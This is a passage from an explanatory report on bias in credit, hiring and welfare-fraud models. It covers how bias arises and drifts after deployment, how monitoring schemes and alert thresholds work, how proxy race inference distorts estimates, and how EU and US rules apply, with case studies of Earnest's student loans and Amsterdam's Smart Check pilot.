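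Here v is the standard deviation of the error. If v is 0.5 for thick files and 1.1 for thin ones, a score of 1 gives an estimate of 0.8 for a thick file but only 0.45 for a thin one. A lender that requires an estimate above 0.5 approves 29% of people with thick files and 23% of those with thin ones, though the two groups are equally creditworthy.

The effect reverses if the lender is less strict. With a requirement of −0.5, it approves 71% of applicants with thick files and 77% of those with thin files, because thin files contain too little evidence to identify the bad risks. Noise therefore hurts a group most when lenders approve only applicants they consider better than average.

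The errors in this example have a ratio of 2.2 to 1, which Blattner and Nelson estimated for minority and other mortgage applicants. In their model of the mortgage market, making scores equally precise for both groups cut the disparity in approval rates by about half.

Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) argue in *Credit Scores* that better models can help. They trained a machine-learning model on the credit reports of a million households and compared it with a standard credit score. The new model was more accurate for everyone, and its accuracy improved most for the groups that the standard score had served worst.

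| AUC | Standard score | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth by income | 0.735 | 0.855 |
| Everyone else | 0.867 | 0.908 |
| People in mostly Black or Hispanic areas | 0.802 | 0.881 |
| People in other areas | 0.864 | 0.910 |

The gap in AUC between the two kinds of area fell from 0.062 to 0.029. The new model was also almost as accurate for thin files as for thick ones.

The two studies may disagree partly because they examined different people. Blattner and Nelson studied mortgage applicants, whereas Albanesi and Vamossy sampled from everyone with a credit file, most of whom had no mortgage. Among mortgage borrowers whose race was on record, the new model ranked Black and Hispanic people about one percentile lower than the old score did. A lender should try a better model before concluding that thin files are the limiting factor, but should not assume that gains in the general population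 will carry over to its own applicants.

Scores can also differ between groups in ways other than accuracy. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2025) documents two forms of bias that point in opposite directions. Among consumers with a score of 650, Black consumers were 14 percentage points more likely than White consumers to fall at least 90 days behind on a debt within four years (Horwich, 2026, *Why do some people pay loans on time?*). By this measure, the score is too generous to Black consumers. But among 25-year-olds who never missed a payment before or afterwards, Black consumers' scores were on average more than 30 points lower than White consumers' scores, so reliable Black borrowers looked riskier than equally reliable White ones.

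VantageScore, the company behind the score, found no statistical bias in its own published analysis. Bakker and colleagues had census records for individuals, whereas VantageScore inferred ethnicity from zip codes. They found that the first bias shrinks as people build up credit files in their twenties, which is consistent with thin files being partly responsible. The bias stays roughly constant after age 30, so longer files alone do not remove it.

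## Monitoring for bias after deployment

A lender's system may come to disadvantage one group once it is in use, even if the lender has corrected its labels, collected enough records on every group and passed all its tests. In Amsterdam, a model for spotting welfare fraud showed new disparities in a live pilot after its developers had adjusted it to treat groups more evenly. Tests before launch cover one version of a model, with one set of rules around it, on past applicants, and the model, the rules and the applicants can all change.

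### How bias develops after launch

Drift is a change after deployment in who applies, or in how the inputs relate to the outcome. Suppose a lender receives 200 applications a month from group B and approves 60% of them. It then advertises on a website for recent graduates, which brings in another 100 applications a month from group B. Most of the new applicants have short credit files, and the model approves 30% of them. Group B's approval rate falls to 50%, although the model scores each applicant as it would have before. The fall may be justified if the new applicants are riskier. But scores are less reliable for people with short files, so the lender should check whether it is turning away good borrowers.

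The link between an input and the outcome can also change. Suppose the model has learned that people who moved home twice in two years often default, because many of them had fallen behind on their rent. A city then demolishes several housing estates where most tenants belong to group B. These tenants also move twice, first to temporary housing and then to a permanent home, but their finances are no worse than before. The model overestimates their risk of default until someone retrains it on more recent loans.

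A lender can widen a disparity without changing the model. Suppose it approves 80% of group A and 70% of group B, so the ratio of B's approval rate to A's is 0.88. When its funding costs rise, it raises the required repayment probability from 80% to 85%. If 15% of A's applicants and 30% of B's have scores between the two thresholds, the approval rates fall to 65% and 40%, and the ratio falls to 0.62.

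An employer that rents a screening tool can change the tool's effects by changing its settings. Workday, for example, says its customers decide how to configure its features. If an employer adds a requirement for three years of unbroken experience, the tool will reject more women who have taken maternity leave. The vendor's tests may have found no disparity because they didn't include that requirement.

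The vendor can also change the tool itself. Suppose an update makes the software misread dates that put the day before the month and find false gaps in some applicants' employment. People who wrote their CVs outside the US would suddenly get lower scores, and the employer might not know about the update.

Staff can introduce bias after the model produces a score. Suppose the model puts 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B just below the threshold, and loan officers approve 20 from A and 5 from B, perhaps because more members of A know someone at the branch and ask for a second look. A test of the scores would not detect this difference. Staff who never question a score are also a risk. Deman (2026) lists this automation bias, along with feedback loops, among the sources of bias that arise when a model is used.

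A feedback loop arises when a system's decisions shape the data used to train its next version. Suppose a hiring tool ranks women slightly too low and recruiters read only the top 50 applications. Fewer women reach the top 50, so fewer get hired. A new version trained to predict who was hired will rank women lower still, and the gap can widen each time the vendor retrains the tool.

### A monitoring scheme

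No single measure would detect all of these changes, so a monitoring scheme needs several.

| Measure, for each group | When it is available | Changes it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate and adverse impact ratio | Immediately | Different applicants, a new threshold, new settings |
| Missing values and typical inputs | Immediately | Different applicants, a faulty data source |
| Share of scores that staff override, in each direction | Immediately | Uneven overrides |
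| Scores on a fixed set of test applications | On demand | A vendor update, new settings |
| Actual repayment or job performance compared with the prediction | Months or years later | A changed link between inputs and outcome |

An employer can extend the paired CV test by submitting a fixed set of invented applications, for example 500, every month and comparing the scores with the previous month's. Because the applications never change, any difference beyond the tool's usual randomness must come from a change to the tool. This can quickly reveal an unannounced update, but it can't detect a change in the real applicants.

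The lender should compare group B's approval rate with group A's in the same month and with B's own rate at launch. If both groups' rates have fallen by a similar amount, the cause is probably general, such as tighter lending. The launch rate should stay the benchmark because a fall of half a point a month is hard to notice from one month to the next but adds up to 6 points in a year. The lender should also choose in advance a few combined groups to monitor, such as women over 50, and measure the model's output separately from the final decision.

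How often to check depends on the number of applicants. A large lender can review selection rates every month and repayment every quarter. An employer with a few dozen applicants a year would learn almost nothing from monthly figures, so it should rely on test applications and pool its results over longer periods.

Some events call for a retest without waiting for the next review:

- a new version of the model, or a new supplier of data
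- a new threshold or a change to the settings
- a new market or advertising channel
- an economic shock
- a cluster of complaints from one group

An organization that controls when a change goes live should retest the tool first. An employer that rents its tool depends on the vendor for the chance to do this, and *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) advises employers to include a term in the contract that requires notice of changes to the tool.

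Two alert levels are probably enough. At the lower level, analysts investigate and check the next month's figures. This might apply when a group's selection rate is more than two standard errors below its usual value, or when its three-month adverse impact ratio falls below 0.90, the level Upstart accepted. At the higher level, the matter goes to someone with the power to stop the system. This might apply when the three-month ratio falls below 0.80, or when an update sharply lowers one group's scores on the test applications.

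That person should be named in advance and should not be responsible for sales or hiring targets. They also need a replacement for the system, such as the previous version of the model or staff trained to make the decisions. A partial stop may be enough. For example, the lender could send every application near the threshold to a loan officer. It should not do this only for members of group B, because treating applicants differently by group may itself be unlawful.

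### How much data it takes to detect a change

Approval rates vary by chance, so the lender needs to know how much variation to expect when nothing is wrong. If group B's usual approval rate is p and n of its members apply in a month, the standard error is:

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.6 × 0.4/200) ≈ 0.035

In about two thirds of months, the rate will be within one standard error, or 3.5 percentage points, of 60%. A fall to 55% is 1.4 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a month at least that bad about once a year. Over three months, 600 members of B apply and the standard error drops to 2 points. The same fall is now 2.5 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 1% of the time.

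Even so, a 5-point drop can go unnoticed. The table covers a case where B's true approval rate has dropped to 55% and an alert occurs when the observed rate is more than two standard errors below 60%.

| Data used | Applicants from B | Alert if the rate is below | Chance of an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 200 | 53.1% | 29% |
| Three months | 600 | 56.0% | 69% |
| Six months | 1,200 | 57.2% | 93% |

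Waiting for more data makes detection more likely, but the harm continues in the meantime. After six months, the lender will have refused about 60 members of B it would have approved before.

The adverse impact ratio is also unreliable over short periods. If the lender usually approves 65% of the 800 members of group A who apply each month, B's true ratio is 0.92, but chance would push the monthly ratio below 0.90 about one month in three. By contrast, if a very large lender has 20,000 applicants from B a month, the standard error of B's monthly approval rate is 0.35 points, so a one-point fall would set off an alert even if it had little practical importance.

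Monitoring many groups produces false alarms. Suppose the lender checks ten groups every month and investigates any rate more than two standard errors below its usual level. Each check has about a 2.3% chance of a false alarm. Over 120 checks a year, the lender should expect nearly three false alarms. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one is 94%.

Raising the alert level to three standard errors would reduce false alarms to about one every six years. But a monthly check would then detect a 5-point fall in group B's rate only 6% of the time. It is better to keep the lower level, treat an alert as a reason to look at new data, and act only if the fall persists.

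### Estimating disparities when group membership is unrecorded

These calculations assume the lender knows who belongs to each group, which it often does not. It can ask people to volunteer the information. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, found that most of the recruitment tools it examined had an optional demographic question at the end. According to the ICO's *Fairness, bias and discrimination*, employers used the answers to monitor for bias, not to choose candidates.

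People who answer may differ from those who do not. Suppose half of group B's 200 applicants answer, and the lender approves 66% of those who do and 54% of those who don't. The lender will record an approval rate of 66% for the group, although the true rate is 60%. The figures can still show a change over time if the same kinds of people answer every month. Asking before the decision also helps, because people who have just been rejected may not bother to reply.

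The alternative is to infer group membership from names and addresses. The usual method in the US is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, describe with this formula:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)]

Here r is a racial or ethnic group, s is a surname and g is an area. P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, P(g | r) is the share of the group's members who live in that area, and the sum covers all groups. Suppose half of the people with the applicant's surname are Black and half are White. The applicant's area is home to 4 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 White Americans. The probability that the applicant is Black is then (0.5 × 4)/(0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1), or 80%.

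The method assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each group. This is often false, since relatives with the same surname may live near one another. US regulators nevertheless used such estimates in a series of car-loan cases, starting with Ally Bank in 2013. Critics questioned whether the estimates were reliable enough to support penalties.

#### Why mislabelling can hide a gap

Suppose the true approval rates are 80% for group A and 60% for group B. The lender's labels are wrong for 5% of the people labelled A and 25% of those labelled B. If the errors are unrelated to approval, the measured rates are:

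- labelled A: 0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 60% = 79%
- labelled B: 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 80% = 65%

The 20-point gap is measured as 14 points and the adverse impact ratio as 0.82 instead of 0.75, so a system that fails the four-fifths test appears to pass it. If the lender knows the two error rates, it can recover the true gap by dividing the measured gap by 0.7 (1 − 0.05 − 0.25).

Mislabelling also makes changes harder to detect. If the true approval rate for B falls by 5 points while A's stays the same, the rate for people labelled B falls by only 3.75 points. The lender would need over five months of data to detect the change as reliably as it could with three months of correctly labelled data.

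The correction fails if labelling errors are related to approval. Suppose the lender labels 800 people A and 200 people B, with the same shares of wrong labels. The 50 members of A whom it labels B live in poorer areas, and it approves 60% of them. The 40 members of B whom it labels A live in richer areas, and it approves 80% of them. If the true approval rates for A and B are still 80% and 60%, the measured rates are about 81% and 56%. The measured gap is therefore about 25 points, compared with a true gap of 20.

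#### The test on North Carolina voters

Xin and colleagues used first names, surnames and locations to assign about 1.85 million North Carolina voters to their most likely racial group. They then compared these labels with the race the voters had reported when they registered. Of the people labelled Black, 73.9% had reported being Black, and of those labelled White, 86.1% had reported being White. But the method labelled nearly a third of Black voters, about 140,000 people, as White.

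They then assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code. The table shows how much higher each group's monthly premiums were than those of White voters, before adjusting for other differences.

| Group | Using reported race | Expected if mislabelling only mixed the groups | Using inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
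| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |

Mixing alone would have made every gap smaller, as in the example with 14 points. Using inferred race reduced the gaps for Hispanic and Asian voters but increased the gap for Black voters. Even after adjusting for age, sex and local income, poverty and unemployment, the estimate for Black voters was still about 30% too high.

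The method is more likely to assign people to the most common racial group in their area. A White person in a mostly Black area may therefore be labelled Black and also pay that area's higher premium. Xin and colleagues found that mislabelling varied with the racial make-up of ZIP codes and was still related to premiums after they accounted for local economic conditions.

This dataset is a severe test because the premiums varied only by ZIP code, age and sex, and the method also uses location to infer race. Loan decisions depend on more facts about the individual, so the distortion may be smaller. But Xin and colleagues cite some lending studies in which inferred race exaggerated disparities and others in which it understated them, so a lender cannot assume that its own estimate errs in a particular direction.

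Xin and colleagues recommend treating inferred race as a diagnostic tool rather than a definitive measure of discrimination. It can help a lender decide where to look for bias. The lender could then check the result against applicants' voluntary answers about their race, or ask a trusted third party to hold the demographic data and calculate the rates for each group without revealing anyone's race to the lender.

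### Article 4a and the strict necessity test

European data protection law tightly restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not special categories, so companies can usually use them to monitor for bias under the ordinary rules. Article 4a of the EU's AI Act, added by an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, lets companies use special category data to detect and correct bias.

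The old rule gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems, the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extends it to deployers, the organizations that use the systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems. Its stated reason is that deployers' actions can also cause bias. For example, an employer can introduce bias by changing a threshold or overriding scores unevenly, which the provider's tests could not have detected.

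The use of sensitive data must be strictly necessary, and the company must meet six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be effective.
2. Technical measures limit re-use of the data and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
3. Only authorized people have access, and the company documents that access.
4. No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
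5. The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not do.

Whether a company meets the strict necessity test depends on what it is trying to find out. An employer that wants to know whether a screening tool marks down CVs that mention a disability charity can test this with invented CVs, so it probably cannot justify using real applicants' health data. If the employer wants to know whether disabled applicants get fewer interviews, it cannot find out from invented CVs, and the case for using real data is much stronger.

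Two of the conditions complicate long-term monitoring. The company must delete the data about individuals once it has corrected a particular bias, even though monitoring continues. It could keep monthly approval rates for each group, provided the groups are large enough that the figures identify nobody. The ban on access by other parties also appears to prevent an employer from sending applicants' ethnicity to the tool's vendor, even though the vendor may be the only one able to fix the model. The employer could send group totals instead.

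Article 4a permits companies to use sensitive data, but employers still have to ask applicants for it, and some will decline. The extension to deployers also does not require them to look for bias. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) still describes it as a potentially clearer route for testing recruitment and credit-scoring systems. The National Law Review reported that, before the amendment passed, the EU's data protection bodies had urged lawmakers to keep the strict necessity test and define the scope clearly.

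### New York City's annual audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, is one of the few laws that require regular bias tests of hiring tools. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), employers that use an automated employment decision tool must get an independent audit every year. The auditor calculates adverse impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must publish a summary on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

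The law covers only some tools and some kinds of bias. It applies if the employer relies entirely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. An employer that gives the score the same weight as an interview could fall outside the law, even if the score determines the outcome in many cases. The law does not require ratios for age or disability, and it sets no minimum ratio. Annual audits are also too infrequent to catch many changes. If a vendor updates its tool in March, the employer may not have to test the new version until the following January.

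Enforcement of New York City's Local Law 144 has been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The department had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. State auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the people who conducted them, the data and methods, and how the companies published the results (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

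The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published bias audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. The sample therefore left out employers that should have published an audit but did not. The violations are also only potential, because the city has not fully investigated them.

The department relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. Candidates may also be unable to tell that an employer skipped its audit. The department replied that it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is weak reassurance because its complaints system was failing and its own reviews had missed most of the potential violations that the state auditors found.

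The department cited limited resources but fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It agreed to track complaints, monitor whether employers carry out their annual audits, and get more technical help from the city's technology office. It would not research why complaints are so rare, set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had identified. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) requires a study of how these tools affect employees.

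### Other US states

Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against a protected group. The law also forbids using ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected group. Employers are therefore responsible for disparities that appear after deployment, but the law does not set a testing schedule. The law also requires employers to tell employees when they use AI for the decisions it covers. Cunningham and Witt report that, as of June 2026, the state had postponed its detailed rules on these notices.

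Connecticut's law will apply to hiring tools from October 2027. Cunningham and Witt explain that it requires written notices to applicants and employees instead of bias audits. An employer cannot defend itself against a discrimination claim by pointing to its use of an automated tool, but courts may consider the employer's efforts to test for bias. This gives employers a reason to keep records of their monitoring, though old test results would be weak evidence about a tool that has since changed.

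Colorado has drafted testing rules for insurers that provide for inferring race when insurers have not recorded it, according to Xin and colleagues. Such tests could miss real disparities or exaggerate them, as the North Carolina results show. States can also impose monitoring through individual settlements, as Massachusetts did with the student lender Earnest.

### What the UK regulator found

Many employers told the ICO that they monitor their recruitment tools continuously, for example with dashboards or monthly bias reviews. Some had also run trials and asked developers about their testing. These reports are encouraging, but they come from the employers themselves, and the ICO did not fully examine how accurate the tools were.

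One employer used a chat-based assessment that rated candidates green, amber or red. A human reviewer could still progress an application rated red. However, the ICO found no evidence that the employer regularly reviewed the ratings for accuracy or bias, or tracked how often reviewers offered jobs to people rated red. Without those figures, the employer could not tell whether its reviewers were correcting the tool's mistakes, adding bias of their own or simply following the ratings.

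The ICO says that organizations are responsible for the tools they use, even if another company built them. It expects employers to keep running their own trials and to be open about how well their tools perform. Trade unions and civil society groups told the ICO that monitoring aggregated results should be standard practice, and that employers should not focus only on whether particular individuals were treated fairly. A disparity of a few points would not be visible in any single case.

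### Monitoring duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act divides monitoring between the provider and the deployer. Under the European Commission's *Article 72*, providers of high-risk systems must collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its life and check that it still meets the Act's requirements. They must write a monitoring plan and include it in the technical documentation. Banks and other financial institutions can build these checks into the monitoring that financial services law already requires, if the protection is equivalent.

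Deployers must monitor the system in use and pass relevant information to the provider. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*. An employer therefore needs someone who can switch the system off without relying on the vendor, and a way to keep hiring without it.

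The deployers' duties will apply to hiring and credit systems from 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, so providers may have only three months to use it before the duties apply. The July 2026 amendment removed the Commission's power to impose a standard plan, so the template in the guidance will be voluntary. This lets providers adapt their monitoring to their systems, but it may make their results harder to compare.

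The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep a system's logs for at least six months, a minimum that may be too short for some checks. Six months is enough to compare selection rates and overrides, but many borrowers who eventually default will not have done so by then. A lender that deleted all its records after six months could not check whether its predictions had become less accurate for one group than for another.

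## Whether bias checks are needed at every stage

A lender that monitors its approval rates every month may wonder why it should also review its inputs and test its training data. The case for checking at the design, development and deployment stages has four premises:

1. Bias can enter separately at each stage.
2. A check can find only the sources of bias that exist when someone carries it out.
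3. A test of outcomes reveals a disparity but not its cause, and it comes after the system has affected people.
4. Later changes can undo the results of earlier checks.

If all four are true, a lender that checks only once will miss some problems or find them late.

There is good evidence that bias can enter at different stages. The US health-care model had the wrong label from the start because it predicted cost instead of illness. An employer can also create a disparity in a sound tool later by adding a requirement for unbroken experience. It is hard to dispute that early checks can miss bias introduced later, since no test before launch can cover an update that the vendor has not written yet.

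The third premise needs a qualification, because a lender can also run a new system on old applications before launch without harming anyone. This gives an early view of outcomes, but it covers only past applicants and doesn't involve the staff who will use the scores.

The fourth premise matters more for systems that stay in use longer. A hiring tool used for a single month has little time to change, while a bank may use a credit model for years.

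The argument also doesn't show that three checks are always better than one. Extra checks help most when they examine different things, because checks that rely on the same faulty data miss the same problems. For example, the developers of the health-care model could have tested at every stage how well it predicted cost for each group, and the model would have passed every time.

### What each check can find

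| Check | Evidence used | Best placed to find | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The chosen outcome, the list of inputs, the written rules | A poor stand-in for the real outcome, an input or rule with no good justification | Proxies that form when inputs combine |
| Development | Training records, the fitted model, test results | Wrong labels, too few cases from a group, combined proxies, unequal error rates | Changes in applicants, staff overrides |
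| Deployment | Live decisions and what happened afterwards | Overrides, new settings, vendor updates, drift | The cause of a disparity, people who never applied |

A welfare fraud model in Rotterdam shows why a design check is useful. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, tested the model and found that it rated a non-Dutch mother with money problems among the riskiest profiles. Being young and speaking little Dutch raised the risk rating further. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) argue that the city could have found such biases before launch by examining the categories of input. Fluency in Dutch, for example, is closely linked to ethnicity, which a reviewer could have seen from the list of inputs without any test data.

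Reading a list of the model's inputs would not have shown how much weight each one had or which combinations the model relied on. Only a test of the fitted model could have shown that. Neither check would have shown how caseworkers treated the people the model flagged.

### Earnest's student loans

In July 2025 the US student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general. The settlement document, an *Assurance of Discontinuance*, contains allegations about all three stages. Earnest denies them, and the settlement avoided a trial.

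#### The alleged faults

Earnest's first model for refinancing student loans was a scorecard. People chose the inputs and weights that they expected to predict default. Until 13 September 2017, one input was the cohort default rate of the applicant's school. The attorney general alleged that this input made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than White applicants to lose points, which affected both approvals and loan terms. The document does not give the size of the disparity.

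Until 30 June 2023, Earnest also automatically rejected anyone who was not a US citizen or permanent resident (green card holder). It applied this "knockout rule" before people completed a full application and without assessing whether they could repay. A test of the final risk scores would have missed the rule's effect, because the people it excluded were never scored. Anyone who read the rule could have seen the risk for applicants born abroad.

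The main allegation about development is that Earnest designed a later model, for new student loans it began offering in 2019, at least partly to replicate its refinancing decisions. Those decisions had relied heavily on individual judgement. Until 2018, underwriters could in practice overrule the refinancing model on approvals and prices, although the written policy required permission from a senior credit officer or committee. They had five pages of factors to consider and no written guidance on how to balance them. One underwriter might give a discount to an applicant with a job at a top law firm, and some applicants with similar finances got different results.

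A model trained to copy biased decisions can preserve the bias after its original source has gone. If the new model learned from decisions made before September 2017, it could have reproduced some of the effect of the school default rate even without using that rate as an input. In a test that compared the model with the old decisions, this would have looked like accuracy.

During deployment, Earnest allegedly never tested its models for disparate impact or its underwriters' decisions for fair-lending problems. Its policy required that its compliance officer receive written certification that each new lending criterion was compliant, but the officer never received one.

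Earnest's records could also have misled anyone investigating a disparity. Staff chose reasons for rejection from a drop-down menu, and they picked another reason when the real one was missing. At various times, the menu left out educational inputs such as the school default rate.

A single thorough review in 2016 might have caught the school default rate and the loosely controlled overrides, but it could not have caught a fault in a model for a product launched in 2019.

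#### What Earnest must do

The settlement requires Earnest to test its models and knockout rules for fair-lending problems every year, and to monitor any decisions that still depend on underwriters' judgement. Earnest must also define "trigger events" that require an extra test, which may include a model update, a new model, a credible complaint from an employee, or a change in regulatory guidance.

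Earnest must keep an inventory of its models that covers their training data, settings, test results and dates of use. If a disparity appears later, analysts can work out which version was responsible. Earnest must also document its lending decisions and keep those records for four years, longer than the six months the EU's AI Act requires for deployers' logs. The data on each applicant must include the inputs, the prediction, how Earnest used the prediction and, for loans that went ahead, any missed payments.

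Earnest may not use the school default rate or school rank in any model, and no new model may replicate the green-card rule. After an initial review and report, the company must report to the attorney general every year for three years. The attorney general can also ask for the underlying data.

In *No AI Law?*, an article for the law firm Hudson Cook, Metrey (2025) advises other lenders to consider similar measures and to apply them to every automated stage that affects who advances. The settlement alleges that Earnest broke the law each time it used school default rates, and it bans the input outright. These terms don't support Metrey's suggestion that the attorney general objected to the lack of testing rather than to the use of the rates.

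The attorney general relied on both ECOA and the state's consumer protection law. Because the CFPB stopped recognizing disparate-impact claims under ECOA in July 2026, a similar case today would probably depend more on state law.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested its welfare fraud model, Smart Check, far more thoroughly than Earnest allegedly tested its loan models. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project together. The main article is *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), and *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* (Lighthouse Reports) explains the analysis. The city could not share individual records under privacy law, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and gave the journalists totals for each group.

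Smart Check flagged welfare applications for investigation, so the favourable outcome for applicants was to not be flagged. Investigators could demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and payments could be late. More than half of the city's investigations of applications found no wrongdoing.

The model used 15 inputs, including past benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. It did not use gender, nationality or age, and its designers tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They removed age after objections from the Participation Council, an advisory body that included people on benefits.

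The training data came from 3,400 past investigations and had two obvious weaknesses. The city admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation, and over half of the cases were labelled "investigation worthy", although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

#### How the city measured and corrected bias

The city focused on the false positive share, the proportion of everyone in a group whom the model wrongly flags. The table compares this with other measures for the first version of the model.

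| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of everyone in the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not need investigating (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

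By the city's measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one. But among people whose applications did not need investigating, it was 70% more likely to flag a non-Dutch applicant. The gap looked smaller by the city's measure because the city had labelled a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants as not needing investigation (40%, compared with 53% of Dutch applicants). By the last measure, Dutch applicants fared worse.

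Before the pilot, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff rechecked the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also examined its caseworkers' decisions and found that the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

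The city then reweighted the training data. Among cases labelled as worth investigating, it gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less. Among the other cases, it did the reverse. This nearly eliminated the difference in false positive shares between Western and non-Western applicants. However, the reweighting widened the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants, and the city did not try to correct the gap between men and women.

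Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still disadvantage migrant women. But the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the project's entry in a public register of government algorithms, reported that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry also included a promise of close monitoring during the pilot. Internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city's data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte both approved the project.

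#### What happened in the pilot

In spring and summer 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also increased the number of investigations, which the city had hoped to reduce, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating.

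Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a threshold that was too low, which is unsurprising given how common "investigation worthy" cases were in the training data. Raising the threshold could have fixed that problem, but the reversal in bias is harder to explain.

Chance may have contributed to the difference between men and women. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of men and 18.3% of women, the gap would be 3.3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.9. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 8% of the time. The investigators' judgement may also have affected the gap, because they decided which flags were wrong.

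Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, gives a more favourable account. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts disagree about whether the model worked, but neither supports a claim that it was free of bias.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. Paul de Koning, who managed it, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating. De Koning and others wanted about another year to improve the model, but the city council backed Groot Wassink's decision. The city estimates that the project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

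Amsterdam's experience is strong evidence that good test results before launch are not enough. The live test led to unnecessary investigations of some applicants, but it let the city stop before the model had screened many more people.

But stopping did not make the process fair, because the city went back to caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased. The City of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a draft letter to the council, accepts that the city cannot fully prevent human bias. It proposes that staff check some applications at random, as well as those that look suspicious. The random checks could show whether staff are overlooking errors in applications from groups they trust more.

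### Testing only the final outcomes

An employer might argue that only the final result matters to applicants, so it should check who gets selected and investigate earlier stages only if it finds a disparity. This approach is cheaper and avoids arguments over inputs that may turn out to be harmless.

Such a test can miss disparities within particular salary or age groups, as an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency shows. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies from 2017 to 2022. Staff searched for candidates on a commercial platform and drew up shortlists for employers. Overall outcomes for men and women were statistically indistinguishable, but for jobs with mid-range salaries, women's shortlisting rate was 0.786 times men's. Women aged 46 to 55 also had a ratio below 0.8.

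These gaps are also outcomes, just for smaller groups, so a more detailed outcome test would have found both. But the data included nobody aged 55 or over, though this group made up 15.6% of the city's labour force. No comparison of selection rates could have revealed this, because there was nobody in the group to compare. Galdón-Clavell found it by comparing the candidates with the local workforce.

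Outcome data also could not identify the causes. Staff kept no record of their search terms or their reasons for choosing candidates, and the platform's vendor did not disclose how it matched and ranked people. An agency that waits for a disparity before looking at earlier stages may find that the evidence it needs was never recorded.

### Models that never change

*Emerging algorithmic bias* tests whether a fixed model needs monitoring even though it applies the same formula to everyone. The study covers 1,739,666 operations at US hospitals for military veterans. The researchers trained models on data from 2013 to predict death, pneumonia or a return to hospital within 30 days of surgery, then measured gaps in the models' performance by race and sex every quarter from 2014 to 2023.

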